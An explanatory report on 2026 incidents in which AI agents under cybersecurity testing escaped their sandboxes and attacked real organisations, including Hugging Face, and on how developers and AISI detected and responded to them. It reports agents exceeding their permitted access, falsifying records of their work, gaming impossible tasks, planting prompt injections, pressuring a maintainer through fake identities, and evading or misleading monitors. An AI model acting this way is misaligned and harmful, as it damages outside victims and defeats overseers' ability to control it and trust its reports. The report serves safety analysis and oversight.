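In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models, running as agents, could exploit software flaws on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the production systems that process its datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

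Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that within hours agents had worked out the answers they had to submit, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded a model for breaking into systems outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the main model involved.

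The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. But OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
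- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package service, responders discovered that someone had gained an administrator's control over it.

OpenAI then rebuilt the service, removed the credentials the agents had shared and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents reached the internet by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed opportunities.

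Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the signals from its security systems, and that combining those signals revealed the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. When it was published, neither company knew whose agents were responsible.

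On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own infrastructure. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them on 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned of its role. Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials while responding to the attack. Its response had limited the harm, and the agents' proposed change to its source code never took effect.

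The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, where the recorded command was not the one the agent had run. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors read. The two findings may concern different attempts, but METR's is a reason for defenders to collect evidence that an agent can't edit, such as network traffic.

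METR's investigation was independent but limited. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they studied and could remove confidential details from the published report. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### An internet connection left open

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude's task was to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding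 between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the firm's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

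Anthropic's safeguards did not detect any of this at the time, and neither did the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact. An automated security system at the public software registry removed the malicious package after about an hour. The research model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

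Anthropic's first search had also missed a case. While collecting records for METR in August, its staff found more runs with internet access, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it attacked was simulated. Its researchers then edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Closing the internet connection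 would have prevented the harm but left both tendencies in the model.

### A maintainer who refused the code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident that month, described in its *Incident Report*. AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks, with internet access deliberately open and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

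In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being careful.

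AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had no monitor designed to watch the test while it was running.

An agent that had exceeded its own instructions also attempted prompt injection, leaving hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools to find. A coding tool with tightly limited permissions would be safer whether the hidden text came from a criminal or from a test that had gone wrong. A classifier on the developer's side could help only if someone had switched it on.

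AISI published its account on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases the same day.

### How long it took to notice

The table gives the time from the start of the harmful activity until the organisation running or providing the model recognised what had happened.

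| Case | Activity began | Organisation recognised it | Delay | Others informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code | Unknown | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown | Public, 13 November 2025 |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face, 20 July |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July | About 3 months | Victims, from 27 July |
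| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | About 7 months | Victims, date unknown |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 6 to 11 weeks | Government, 10 September |
| AISI's test runs | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | 3 days | Public, 4 August |

In the Medicare case, which involved the online portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI knew about the incident in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later. Anthropic began informing victims three days after finding the first incidents. Victims who don't know about a breach can't change their passwords or check what is missing, so how quickly a company reports an incident matters as well as how quickly it notices.

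Detection was fastest where software monitored network traffic or other security signals, and slowest where the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had read. US Rep. Casar's office argued in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the April incident. Anthropic's account supports this, since the company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

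Even the shortest delay in the table was long compared with the speed of the attacks. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems in about an hour. In the Hugging Face attack, the company's credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after its internal data first leaked, according to OpenAI's timeline. Any agent reading the board could then use them.

An early alert also achieves little if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They correctly traced it to the test but did not recognise how serious it was.

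### Safeguards that were switched off

The agents under test ran without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later tried some of those safeguards on the same tasks. In early experiments, its usual system prompt and software for coding agents cut the agents' tendency to break into outside systems by more than 99 per cent. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked.

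Anthropic similarly concluded that the cyber classifiers it uses with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it disclosed in July, and that a classifier that checks actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. But a blocked agent might have tried something else, which a fixed test doesn't capture.

Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run. They caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to repeat its mistake of treating the targets as simulated. A rule based on network addresses would not have depended on the model's explanation.

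Safeguards can also be missing outside tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Bounties that test such a classifier can't reveal this kind of gap, because they only measure how well the classifier works where it is running.

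### Incidents that nobody reports

AISI's figures come closest to a rate because AISI reported how many runs it made. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). But the runs were not independent, since later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution. The same models might behave very differently on a task they could complete.

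In Anthropic's July figures, the rate was far lower, at six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Few of those runs can have combined an unreachable target with an open connection that the model was told didn't exist. When Anthropic simulated similar conditions with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Neither rate can be used to predict how often a customer's agent would take such an action, because customers rarely tell an agent to attack something.

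Reports also cover only the incidents that someone noticed and chose to publish. The missed January case shows that a company can overlook an incident in a deliberate search even when it has the records. Companies that found nothing may have searched less thoroughly. If the victims in Anthropic's cases are typical, many companies would not notice if they were attacked this way.

Successful defences are even harder to see, because there is usually no incident to report when a classifier blocks a request or when an AI assistant writes a strange draft that nobody sends. The published cases therefore don't show what share of attacks safeguards stop. Comparing developers by their number of incidents would also be unfair to those that search hardest and publish most.

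According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that investigators make such reports more informative by establishing facts such as the conditions of the incident, which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have done worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to find out whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the planned changes would address it. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI, but METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

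### What developers changed

The first changes OpenAI and Anthropic made were pauses in training. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI also paused some of its other training for two weeks, and that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) specifies that its pause covered the higher-risk tasks in reinforcement learning. Anthropic had resumed most of these tasks by the end of August.

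Both companies then strengthened containment. OpenAI now runs risky code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions, so a single flaw should no longer give access to the internet. Anthropic asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check the sandbox before every test and confirm that each task can be solved. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that no connection exists, so that the instruction still applies if a model finds one. AISI is adding finer network controls and will require a reason for any internet access.

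Monitoring has become wider and faster. For most tests, Anthropic used to review only a sample, after they had run. It now has a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the action runs, end the task and alert a person. OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring and aims to cover every model connected to tools. It intends to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must pause the work.

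An hour would have been too slow to stop the agents from sharing Hugging Face's credentials. But OpenAI says its new monitor would have alerted staff to the agents' earlier activity more than a day before the breach. The monitor's value therefore depends on whether it catches the preparation for an attack, and whether staff take a harmless-looking sign more seriously than they did on 27 June. AISI's planned monitor, like Anthropic's, would be able to block an action immediately.

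Developers are also trying to change the models. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed tasks in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the trained model would break out of its sandbox and attack other companies, while the same model without that training did not go nearly as far. This supports removing such tasks from training, but doing so is difficult at scale. Anthropic had already frozen its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged over 10 per cent of them for repair. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

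Newer models behave better in Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time. OpenAI plans to penalise misbehaviour more consistently during reinforcement learning. This carries a risk, because Baker and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can learn to hide what a monitor penalises. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid encouraging such hiding.

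In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that safety cases should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. All three had failed before the attack on Hugging Face: training had rewarded break-ins, the sandbox depended on a service with unknown flaws, and the staff who received an alert let the test continue. A convincing safety case would therefore also have to specify who can stop a test, how quickly they must decide, and what happens if they don't respond.
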